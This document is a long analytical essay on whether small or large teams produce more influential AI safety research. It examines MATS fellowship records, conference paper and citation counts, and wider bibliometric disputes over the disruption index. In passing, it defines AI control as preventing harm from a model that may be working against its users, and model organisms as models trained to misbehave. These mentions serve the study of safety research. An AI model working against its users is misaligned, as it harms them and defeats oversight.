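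Mentors' evaluations could help with fellows who have no papers. In cohorts 6 to 9, mentors' ratings averaged 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10, and around 25% to 35% of fellows counted as high quality. But according to MATS, a single overall impression explains 60% to 70% of the variation in the separate scores. A mentor who is also a co-author can't judge the project neutrally, so outside experts would still have to read the reports.

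The record should grow quickly, because MATS began running three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. If each cohort had 120 fellows for ten weeks, and three-quarters of them continued for six months, the fellows would do about 200 researcher-years of work annually, more than eight times the total for cohort 5. MATS alone could then supply much of the small-team data for a comparison with large teams.

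### Repeat fellows and other programmes

Adding other fellowships to the count would give a broader picture, as long as each one reports on everyone it admitted. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page doesn't meet that condition. ERA, a fellowship in technical research and policy, has supported more than 200 fellows. The page shows testimonials from 12 and names 27 alumni as a selection of those now working on risks from advanced AI. That is a reasonable way to advertise a programme, but it doesn't give the share of fellows who produced research, let alone influential research.

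Some people also appear in the records more than once. The cohort 5 page credits 32 different fellows, seven of whom appear on the cohort 6 page. People can move between programmes too. Naci Cankaya, whose testimonial is on MATS's home page, did research with one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. ERA's selected alumni include a Pranav Gade, and MATS credits a fellow of the same name on a 2023 paper.

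Repeat fellows can distort counts of people and papers, but not totals of researcher-years, since ten weeks at one programme and twelve at another add up to 22 weeks of work. Two programmes might both claim a paper that a fellow began at one and finished at the other, which would count the hit twice without double-counting the time. An analyst should therefore merge the lists by person and by paper before calculating anything.

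Assigning each person to their latest programme, as the MATS analysis does with its cohorts, creates a different error. If a fellow writes an influential paper in cohort 5 and returns for cohort 7, the paper counts towards cohort 7, and cohort 5 looks less productive than it was. This is the same mistake as sorting teams by their present size, and it has the same remedy.

Papers by fellows who later became mentors can also be counted twice. Joseph Bloom was a fellow in MATS cohort 5 and later published a paper as a mentor at LASR Labs, another research programme. That paper could fairly appear in lists of work by MATS alumni and work from LASR, but it should count only once in a combined total, and not at all in a measure of what fellows achieved during MATS.

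### How typical fellows are

Even a perfectly measured hit rate for MATS would describe an unusual kind of small team. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, so its fellows are likely to be more productive than most newcomers who start a project on their own.

The application data suggest that part of the fellows' output probably reflects skills they already had. The working analysis used information from applications, such as education and, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores, to predict which fellows would publish. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fellow who published got a higher predicted score than one who did not. It was between 0.72 and 0.78 in the four cohorts tested, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. For cohorts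 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record.

Fellows also have help that an independent pair may lack. They currently get a stipend of $1,250 a week, $2,000 a week for computing, and support from mentors who often work at large organisations. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who went on to join Anthropic, recalls that his mentor Ethan Perez got the team access to more models and a lot of computing. A project like that has a small team but relies on connections to a company with far more resources. Its success is stronger evidence for small teams with that kind of support than for those without it.

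Other differences could make fellows less productive than small teams in general. Many are new to the field and have only ten weeks before they must find another job or an extension. In the spring 2024 retrospective, fellows said they were just starting to build momentum when the main phase ended. Three experienced researchers who have worked together for years could easily have a higher hit rate than three fellows who met at the start of the program.

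MATS could learn more about the effect of its selection and support by following people it almost admitted. For summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Those who never received a place are probably closer in ability to the admitted fellows than the other applicants are, and many will have done research elsewhere. If MATS tracked both groups for three years and recorded everyone's research time, it could use the waitlisted applicants to estimate how researchers of similar ability do without the programme. Some would join large teams, so the same records could also help compare small teams with large ones.

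## What publication and citation data show about organisations

Fellowship records mostly cover people working in small groups. Conference proceedings also cover companies and universities, so outsiders can use them to compare organisations. But proceedings list only finished papers that reviewers accepted, and don't show how long anyone worked on each one.

### Safety papers at three conferences

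A 2026 count covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each a subfield. There were 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

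The compilers searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model checked each match and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the paper. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list. MATS led 48 of them, the Montreal research institute Mila led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. The order changes if organisations get credit for every paper with at least one of their researchers among the authors. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

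The order reverses partly because company researchers often join papers that someone else leads. The rules for choosing a leader also favoured fellowships and academic institutes. A company counted as the leader only if its own researchers led the paper, while a fellowship could count even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements. The compilers credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Anthropic or DeepMind. They acknowledged this difference and estimated that their search had missed about 10% of affiliations, which could easily change the order of three organisations separated by six papers.

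### Credit for mentored projects

Many of the disputed papers probably come from mentoring. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's team working on existential risks from AI had advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Farquhar and Shah (2026) explain in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team often has ideas for projects that gain little from being inside a large laboratory, so it can be better for outsiders to do them. A single mentor can have a large effect on the totals. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at DeepMind, has worked with about 60 fellows, according to his MATS profile (*Neel Nanda*).

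Suppose a DeepMind researcher spends a tenth of her time for nine months mentoring four MATS fellows, who each work full-time on the project for six months. The five publish a paper. If credit goes to the leading organisation, MATS gets the whole paper, and if it goes to every affiliation, DeepMind gets a whole paper too. But the mentor worked only 0.075 researcher-years, less than 4% of the total. Dividing a whole paper by her time alone would give DeepMind about 13 papers per researcher-year.

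How to assign credit depends on the purpose of the count. In a comparison of small and large teams, this counts as one small-team paper, regardless of who employed its five authors. To measure an organisation's productivity, an analyst could divide credit for the paper by time worked or by author, as in fractional counting, provided the denominator of the productivity measure covers the same people.

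A funder choosing between more mentors and more fellowships needs to know what would have happened without each. If the fellows had no project without the mentor, and the mentor had no time to do the project herself, each can fairly claim that the paper would not exist without them, but adding those claims together would count the paper twice.

Affiliations can also hide the role of a fellowship. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship and found universities at the centre of the network. A reader pointed out that fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions. The researchers agreed that this could exaggerate the universities' role, since fellows may also list their graduate programme as their affiliation.

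### Papers per researcher-year

An analyst needs staff numbers to turn paper counts into rates. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 FTEs worked on technical safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. It lists 30 at Google DeepMind, though a reader thought the safety team had more than 40 people. Over the roughly seven and a half years from 2019 to mid-2026, a constant staff of 30 would have worked 225 researcher-years, and a constant staff of 40 would have worked 300.

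| Google DeepMind, conference papers per researcher-year | 30 staff | 40 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 42 papers it led | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 107 papers with any DeepMind author | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although all four describe the same organisation over the same years. The true range is wider because the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. If it averaged 20 people over the period, the rates would be 0.28 and 0.71.

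The papers and the staff figures also cover different people. In 2024 a member of the team put its size at 30 to 50, depending on where one drew the boundary, but excluded colleagues working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model). The conference count includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness, so some of DeepMind's 107 papers may come from people outside the staff estimate, which would make the rate too high.

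Publication counts leave out unpublished work. According to Shah and Farquhar, one part of their team at Google was putting most of its effort into experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. The team had not yet published that work or most of its work on safeguards for Google's models.

McAleese estimated each organisation's staff partly from its publications, so an organisation that publishes a lot may get a higher staff estimate. Dividing papers by estimated staff would then make organisations look more alike in productivity than they are.

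One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years were all upwards, and suggested that he might be undercounting the present field by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed how he modelled their growth. The errors also seem to vary between organisations. McAleese listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put the figure at about 18. If DeepMind's true figure is 40, correcting both counts would lower the centre's papers per FTE relative to DeepMind's by about a quarter.

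The list also leaves out most of the people who write safety papers. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the compilers could search in full, only 150 had a link to a tracked organisation or funder. Dividing all 954 by McAleese's staff total gives 1.6 papers per FTE, while using only the 150 linked papers gives 0.25. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a tracked funder may have supported researchers that total doesn't include.

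The 20 FTEs listed for MATS do not measure its fellows' working time. MATS started in late 2021, so 20 people would have worked about 90 researcher-years by mid-2026, and its 48 papers would give a rate of 0.53 papers per researcher-year. But MATS had already supported 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026. If they averaged as much programme time as cohort 5, they worked about 167 researcher-years, and the rate is 0.29. Adding six months of later work for each fellow lowers it to 0.12. On these rough figures, the choice of denominator can change MATS's rate by a factor of four.

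These rates count accepted papers, not hits. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and reviewers decide before anyone knows how influential a paper will be. If a hit is a paper in the most-cited tenth, only about 230 of the 2,328 papers are hits. If a tenth of DeepMind's papers were hits, it would have between 0.014 and 0.048 hits per researcher-year, depending on how papers are attributed and how researchers are counted. Its actual share may be much higher or lower, and estimating it requires citation data.

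### How unequal citations are

Safety research is well cited on average. For articles from 2017 to 2022, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found 33 citations per safety article, compared with 16 for AI research as a whole. But most articles get far fewer than the average. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, averaging 48 citations each. The 1,643 that rank among the most-cited tenth worldwide average 235. That 14% of the articles has 68% of the citations, and the rest average about 18 each.

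Rankings of organisations can depend on how success is measured. In the same data, about 25% of Tsinghua University's safety articles are in the most-cited tenth, compared with 20% of Carnegie Mellon's, but Carnegie Mellon's articles have a higher average number of citations (90, compared with 57). The first measure counts every article above the threshold equally.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. It divides credit for each paper and its citations among organisations according to how many of the paper's authors came from each. The table gives the results for all generative AI papers.

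| Organisation | Papers, by share of authors | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

For safety and reliability papers alone, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities. But in ETO's data, IBM's safety articles average 45 citations and Amazon's 59, both below the averages for MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

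Averages for companies with few papers are also sensitive to missing data. The data from Strauss and colleagues omit citations to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Including the paper's roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480. OpenAlex, the open catalogue that supplied most of the data, had none of Anthropic's papers, so the researchers collected them from the company's website.

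Selective publication can also raise an organisation's average citations per paper. Suppose two organisations each write 100 papers, of which ten would get 200 citations each if published and 90 would get ten each. The first publishes everything and averages 29 citations. The second publishes the ten best and only 20 of the rest, and averages about 73. The second looks more than twice as influential per paper, although it has fewer citations in total and its researchers did equally good work.

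### The effect of famous names

Companies' papers are also more likely to be extremely well cited. Allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that the companies' papers had around a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with at most about 2% for the universities' papers, making the odds about 4.5 times as high. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites earlier research on AI conference papers that also found industrial teams more likely to produce highly cited work.

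The gap could have several causes. Companies have more computing power and may hire better researchers. Their papers describe models that many people use and therefore cite. Researchers are probably also more likely to read a paper from a famous laboratory. Controlling for topic doesn't separate these explanations, so the whole gap can't be attributed to prestige.

Prestige complicates comparisons between team sizes because small teams can have famous co-authors too. If four unknown researchers publish with a well-known mentor, some of their citations may come from the mentor's reputation. An analyst who ignores this could conclude that small teams are unusually productive, even though many have no such mentor.

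Review scores could help measure how much prestige affects citations. ICLR publishes them, and its reviewers don't officially know who wrote a paper. An analyst could match papers with similar scores and compare the citations of those with and without an author from a large AI company. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of that effect, though reviewers sometimes recognise a paper from its preprint, and scores are a noisy measure of quality.

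### Research that the counts leave out

A 2020 bibliographic database is an early example of how the choice of papers can affect a ranking. It covered research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. The compilers tried to include everything that 17 safety-focused organisations had published in conventional formats since 2016, about 360 items. They could ask these organisations for lists of publications, but finding papers by unaffiliated researchers took too long.

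A reader objected that the database left out some of the most-cited work. It included *AugMix*, a 2019 paper with DeepMind co-authors on making image classifiers more reliable. It omitted another 2019 paper by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, on how well classifiers cope with corrupted images. That paper had no DeepMind co-author but had four times as many citations as *AugMix*, which would have put it far ahead of everything else on the 2019 list. The reader worried that such omissions were especially unfair to junior PhD students.

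One of the compilers replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer emails. He added the missing paper but thought that neither it nor *AugMix* really belonged, because people would have written both even without concern about transformative AI. The reader answered that, by this standard, about half of the DeepMind papers did not belong either. A strict rule about motivation could have settled the matter either way. In practice, whether the compilers considered a paper depended partly on where its author worked.

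The case is also slight evidence against explaining citations by prestige alone, since the paper without the famous co-authors was cited much more. But that paper came out several months earlier and introduced a benchmark, and researchers cite the paper whenever they use the benchmark.

The 2026 count avoids the problem of tracked organisations because it starts from every accepted paper, but it misses research that never goes to these conferences. Only nine of its 2,328 papers are on AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. Only five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. The count gives each paper only one subfield, so some control research may appear under monitoring, which has 53 papers. Still, a reader of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* noted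 that it had found no control papers.

These omissions affect both small and large teams. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and 707 alignment papers from a preprint server. Most posts had one author and almost all had fewer than five, while some preprints had more than 60. The posts' low author counts are partly due to the forum introducing joint authorship late, so some posts may have had unnamed contributors. Excluding forum posts therefore removes a lot of small-team work, both influential and forgotten.

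Large teams also publish outside the three conferences. The CoinRun paper and the five-author paper on sparse autoencoders each appeared at one of the three, but Anthropic released *Constitutional AI* as a preprint and *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website. The conference count therefore leaves out two of the best-known large-team results.

Adding preprints only partly fixes this. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, which began with about 350 and grew by looking for others that cited at least three of them. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that the preprint versions of the team's web articles had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the originals. An analyst who looked up only the preprints would record influential work as failures.

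Hand-compiled reviews can include such work. *Methodology* describes how one team reviewed technical safety research for the year to November 2025. The review has about 800 links, including forum posts, but the team says that it mostly captures work that is easy to write up as a paper and that they used only public information.

### What the public data could now show

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether AI safety papers with more authors receive more citations than others from the same year and subfield. Strauss and colleagues compared citations by organisation, not by team size. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied the number of authors on AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, but not whether larger teams received more citations. Papers with only academic authors had the smallest teams, while those that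 combined academic and company authors had the largest, averaging between about 5.7 and nearly 7 authors.

The year matters partly because author lists are getting longer, and the subfield matters because some kinds of research need more people. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mentions a 77-author language benchmark and a 100-author summary of competition results. Benchmarks also attract many citations, so comparing them with theoretical papers would confuse the effect of team size with the effect of the topic.

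An analyst could start with the 585 safety papers in the conference count from 2019 to 2024 and find how many citations each received in its first two years. The most-cited tenth in each year and subfield, about 58 papers, would count as hits. Subfields with only a few papers would have to be combined. The 2020 database could not have been used for this because its citation totals weren't broken down by date.

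The main difficulty would be the shortage of papers by large teams. Three of the 35 papers listed for MATS cohort 6 had 15 or more authors. If the share is similar in the conference count, large teams wrote about 50 of the 585 papers and can expect about five hits. Detecting a twofold difference takes at least 17 hits from large teams, however many hits small teams have, according to the formula for statistical power given earlier. It would be better to use the exact number of authors on every paper and estimate how the chance of a hit changes when that number doubles.

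The field's best-known papers may have more authors than the argument for small teams suggests. *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers chosen to represent what researchers see as the field's most important work. These papers have 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper, which is above the cut-off of eight for a small team. A few papers with very long author lists could have raised the average, so the median would be more informative.

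Even a clear result would be a rate per paper, not per researcher-year. Suppose 10% of papers with four authors are hits, and 30% of papers with 20 authors. The larger teams do better per paper, but if each author spends a year on the paper, the small teams produce 0.025 hits per researcher-year and the large ones 0.015. Author lists alone can't show how much time people spent.

The effect of team size would also be hard to separate from the researchers' abilities. The best comparison would follow the same people as they move between small and large teams, but most authors have too few papers for this. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 20,690 authors on 6,442 safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences, and only 22% of those authors had more than one paper in the set.

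Including rejected papers could recover some of the missing failures. ICLR keeps most of its rejected submissions public, with their authors' names, so an analyst could start with the conference's public submissions instead of only its accepted papers. Many rejected papers reappear at another conference and should be counted only once. Projects that never led to a submission would still be missing.

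## What studies of science in general found about team size

AI safety may have too few papers to show whether team size matters, but science as a whole has tens of millions. The best-known study of them concluded that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. This conclusion depends on an unusual measure, and researchers now disagree about whether it is right. It seems to support the argument from famous small-team results, and it draws on a whole database of papers instead of a list of successes.

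### How the disruption index works

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to study patents. It uses citations to estimate whether a piece of work replaced the work it built on or added to it. If later authors cite a paper without citing its references, the paper scores as disruptive. If they cite the paper and its references together, it scores as developmental. The formula is

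D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

where N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. Scores run from −1 (fully developmental) to 1 (fully disruptive).

Suppose a paper has one reference. Six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the reference. The paper's score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

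*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) illustrates the index with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper introduced a model of self-organised criticality, which is how systems can reach a tipping point on their own. It scores 0.86 because most later papers cite it without citing its references. A 1995 paper reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted in the 1920s. It scores −0.58 because later papers almost always cite it together with Bose's and Einstein's original work. The experiment led to a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

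### The dispute over small teams

Wu and colleagues scored 24 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, as well as patents and software projects, for disruption. In all three, disruption fell as teams grew. Of the articles with one author, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of those with ten authors. But larger teams were more likely to write papers in the most-cited 5%, so even in this study, the small-team advantage would disappear if a hit were defined by citations per paper.

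People who choose to work alone may differ from people who join large teams. To account for this, Wu and colleagues used software to match papers to about 38 million authors, then compared papers by the same person. A person's papers were still less disruptive when they had more co-authors. This is good evidence against the idea that small teams are more disruptive only because they contain more original people. But a scientist may save strange ideas for solo papers and join large teams to work on established questions. The main comparison controlled only for the year and ten broad fields, and a finer check on topics covered 10,000 authors.

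Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that the index falls when reference lists get longer, whatever a paper contributes. Suppose the paper in the example above had also cited a second study. One of the six papers cites that study too, as do ten papers that cite neither the original paper nor its first reference. N_F is now 5, N_B is 3 and N_R is 12, so the score drops from 0.4 to 0.1. The average article in the journal *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so an analyst who ignores reference lists could blame team size for a decline caused by longer lists.

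Starting in 2011, the journal PNAS published some papers in a longer, online-only format but reviewed them in the same way as the others. The online-only papers averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the rest, and their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero. The difference in the number of references accounted for the whole gap in scores.

Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. After this adjustment, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they considered too small to guide policy. They also objected to the 2019 study's use of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others.

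Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from each paper's first five years. Wu was also the lead author of the 2019 study. With the same controls and a five-year window, Lin and colleagues also found that disruption rose with team size, but with windows of ten years or more, it fell. They got the same reversal when they scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 over a short and a long period, so differences between older and newer papers don't explain it. They interpret this to mean that small teams' work often takes a decade or more to have its full effect.

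Because each side could by this point choose an analysis that supported it, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every combination of the disputed choices on one set of 108,322 papers, mostly in biology and medicine. They tried five versions of the index, four citation windows, and models with and without comparisons between papers by the same person. Larger teams' papers were significantly less disruptive in 222 of the 320 resulting models and significantly more disruptive in 38.

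They then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, which used a five-year window, ignored citation counts or did not compare people with themselves. Small teams scored higher in 58 of the remaining 60 models, and the other two showed no significant difference. But each extra author lowered the score by only 0.009 standard deviations on average, so a team of seven would score about 0.05 standard deviations below a team of two. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally.

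For comparison, they estimated that authors in the top tenth for disruption scored at least 0.30 standard deviations above the typical author. This suggests that choosing the right people matters more than choosing how many. However, the average author had only three or four papers in the data, and some had two. With so few papers each, some authors would score far above the middle by chance alone, as with small schools and rural counties, so the true differences between authors are probably smaller than estimated.

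The latest challenge is Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), which analysed 47 million papers and attributed most of the small-team advantage to shorter reference lists. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their lists were about as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. This held whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit, so the choice of citation window cannot explain the result.

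They also shuffled the links between papers, which removed any real information about disruption. Disruption scores still fell as reference lists grew, by about 85% as much as in the real data, so much of the relationship comes from the formula for the score.

Their alternative, the One-Reference Disruption Index or 1D, scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. In the example with two references, the paper scores 0.4 against the first and 0.33 against the second, for an average of 0.37. Adding the second reference therefore lowers the 1D score only from 0.4 to 0.37, while it cut the standard score to 0.1. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

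Huang and Xie tested which index was better using six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. Depending on the list, a breakthrough paper had a 94% to 98% chance of outscoring an ordinary paper on the 1D index. On the standard index, the chance ranged from 26% to 79%, so for some lists it did worse than chance.

### Where the studies still conflict

Huang and Xie treat the effect of reference lists as an error to remove, but Leibel and Bornmann think short lists could be part of how small teams disrupt science, because authors with a new idea may have little earlier work to cite. Their example is the 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, which cited only six references. If they are right, comparing teams as if they all cited the same number of references would hide a real difference between small and large teams.

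That disagreement cannot explain the whole conflict. Half of Leibel and Bornmann's 60 preferred models also controlled for the number of references, and at least 29 of those 30 still favoured small teams. The more important difference may be that Huang and Xie did not compare the same people in teams of different sizes. Across all 320 models, adding that comparison shifted the average estimate towards small teams by more than the large-team advantage found with Petersen and colleagues' method.

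Another difference is how citations are treated. All 60 preferred models adjusted for citation counts, but a paper's 1D score can rise just because more papers cite it. Suppose that a fifth of the papers citing a study also cite one of its references, and that another 100 papers cite only the reference. With 100 citations, the study scores 0.3 against that reference, and with 900 it scores 0.54. Prizewinning papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations, which could explain some of 1D's success with the lists of breakthroughs and some of its rise with team size.

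The random deletions could also favour large teams. They may remove the study a paper most depends on, making the paper look more original than one that really had few sources. Papers by larger teams lost more references, so this effect could be greater for them. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which earlier studies remain, and do not claim that adding authors causes disruption. A more direct test of the disagreement would be to calculate 1D for the same people's papers in small and large teams, with and without adjusting for citations.

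An earlier study, *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology* (Lin and Wu, 2023), counted the first recorded uses of scientific concepts in paper titles instead of using the index. Among 88 million papers, teams of two were the most likely to introduce a new concept, and the likelihood fell as teams grew larger. But the correlation between team size and new concepts was almost zero (−0.002). Even if researchers eventually agree on the direction of the effect, it may be too small to matter to a funder.

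### Lone inventors and teams

Studies of patents provide more evidence about failures. Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, studied over half a million patented inventions and found that people who worked alone had more very poor results and fewer breakthroughs than teams did. Both disadvantages were greatest for inventors who didn't belong to an organisation. The study tested the usual defence of small teams, which is that they take more risks and so have more failures but also more breakthroughs.

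Singh and Fleming's explanation is that teams combine a wider range of ideas and are stricter about which ones to pursue. Varied technical experience among members did more to prevent poor results than to produce breakthroughs, compared with a wide network of outside collaborators.

If teams do reject more weak ideas, the patent records will make them look more efficient than they are. Suppose a team and a lone inventor each spend two years on four ideas, three of them bad. The team patents only the good one, while the lone inventor patents all four. Both spent the same share of their time on bad ideas, but only the lone inventor has poor patents on record.

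Whether teams do better also depends on the kind of invention. Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, compared utility patents, which cover how something works, with design patents, which cover how it looks. Lone inventors were less likely than teams to achieve breakthroughs in utility patents, but not in design patents. Chan and colleagues suspected the reason was that a design is hard to divide into parts that people can work on separately.

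To test this, they looked only at utility patents and used an algorithm to count the separate parts of each invention. Lone inventors did relatively better on inventions that were hard to divide, where teams had to spend more effort on coordination. Lone inventors who had previously collaborated could outperform teams on such inventions. A person working alone may therefore still owe some of their success to earlier teams.

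AI safety projects differ in how easily they can be divided. For a defence against jailbreaks, separate groups can handle detectors, data collection and attacks on the system. Developing a new definition of what it means for a model to pursue the wrong goal is harder to divide among twenty people. But the patent results can't settle how large a safety team should be, because Singh and Fleming compared lone inventors with teams of two or more. The two-person and five-person projects that people cite in favour of small teams would all count as teamwork in their comparison.

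### Success per paper and success per person

All of these studies have survivorship bias too, even though they cover millions of cases, because they begin with published papers or granted patents and miss abandoned projects. The disruption studies also leave out uncited papers. Huang and Xie report that 39% of single-author papers had no recorded citations, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

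Leaving out uncited papers makes small teams look better. In the 2019 study, single-author papers were about six times as likely as ten-author papers to be among the most disruptive 5%. If each team size had the same share of uncited papers as in the other study, and none of those papers were disruptive, including them would reduce the ratio to a little over four. This correction is rough because the two studies used different databases. Counting projects that never became papers could also raise or lower the ratio.

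Like the counts of conference papers, these studies measure success per paper rather than per researcher-year. Suppose a paper with two authors has a 1% chance of being a hit and a paper with six authors has a 2% chance. The larger team does twice as well per paper, but its chance per author is 0.33%, compared with 0.5% for the smaller team.

Accounting for time can reverse the result again. If the two authors each spent two years on their paper and the six each spent six months on theirs, the smaller team's paper took four researcher-years and the larger team's took three. Their rates are then 0.25% and 0.67% per researcher-year.

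| Invented example | Two authors | Six authors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit per paper | 1% | 2% |
| Chance per author | 0.5% | 0.33% |
| Time each author spends | 2 years | 6 months |
| Chance per researcher-year | 0.25% | 0.67% |

Wu and colleagues found that a single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%. Counted per person, that is a fivefold advantage for the single author. But if the single author spent five times as long on the paper as each team member did, both would produce such papers at the same rate per researcher-year.

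*Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bikard, Murray and Gans, 2015) used data closer to what a funder needs. According to NBER's *Scientific Teamwork*, the study followed the annual research activity of 661 MIT faculty scientists over three decades and examined when they chose to collaborate. Because there are yearly records for each scientist, a year without publications can lower the average instead of disappearing from the data.

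They treat collaboration as a trade-off because it can make scientists more productive but also means sharing the credit. How institutions divide that credit can therefore affect team size. Suppose two scientists could each write one paper a year alone, or 1.5 papers a year together. If their university gives each of them full credit for joint papers, both do better by collaborating, even though their combined output falls from two papers to 1.5. If it divides the credit equally, each gets credit for only 0.75 papers and would do better working alone. Large teams may therefore be common in a field because they help careers, whether or not they help research.

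Yearly publication records show how many people wrote each finished paper, but not how a scientist divided the year between solo and joint projects. If a joint project fails, the lost time lowers the scientist's output, but the records don't show that a team project was the cause. MIT professors are also a selected group, since the university hired them partly for their earlier success.

### What applies to AI safety

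Most of the evidence compares teams that would all count as small or medium-sized in AI safety. Teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the articles in the 2019 study, and Huang and Xie put all teams of ten or more into one group. Neither result provides much evidence about whether a safety project should have five people or fifty.

Computer science and engineering were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern that Wu and colleagues found, possibly because their database covered journals but not conference proceedings. AI safety researchers publish mainly at conferences, on forums and on company websites, so a finding about journal articles in biology or physics may not apply to their work.

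The standard index would also work poorly on safety papers. If a database doesn't include a paper's references, citations to them drop out of the formula, and the paper can look more disruptive than it is. Leibel and Bornmann tried to avoid this by keeping only papers whose references were all in their database, which left 187,103 out of 8.6 million before they applied other criteria. Safety papers often cite forum posts and web articles that such databases miss. Theoretical work by one or two people may cite the most forum posts, so the error could make small teams look more disruptive than they are.

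Most safety papers are also too recent for a ten-year citation window. Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization came out in 2021, so its ten-year score won't be available until 2031. If small teams' work takes longer to gain influence, counting citations after two years would make their hit rate look too low. But the delay may be shorter in such a fast-moving field. The five-author paper on sparse autoencoders had over 1,000 citations within about three years. An analyst could measure hits after two years and again after five to see whether the ranking changes.

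Wu and colleagues found that, among papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged support from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because reviewers preferred safe proposals, applicants wrote what they thought reviewers wanted, or teams felt bound to follow their original plans. AI safety funders choose projects differently, so they may not have this problem. But a small team's record before it gets a grant may not predict what it will do with one.

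A study could compare the same people in teams of different sizes by looking at former MATS fellows who joined large companies. Most of them worked in small teams first, when they had less experience, so if they produced more hits later, either experience or team size could explain the improvement. The study would also need people who moved from a large company to a small group.
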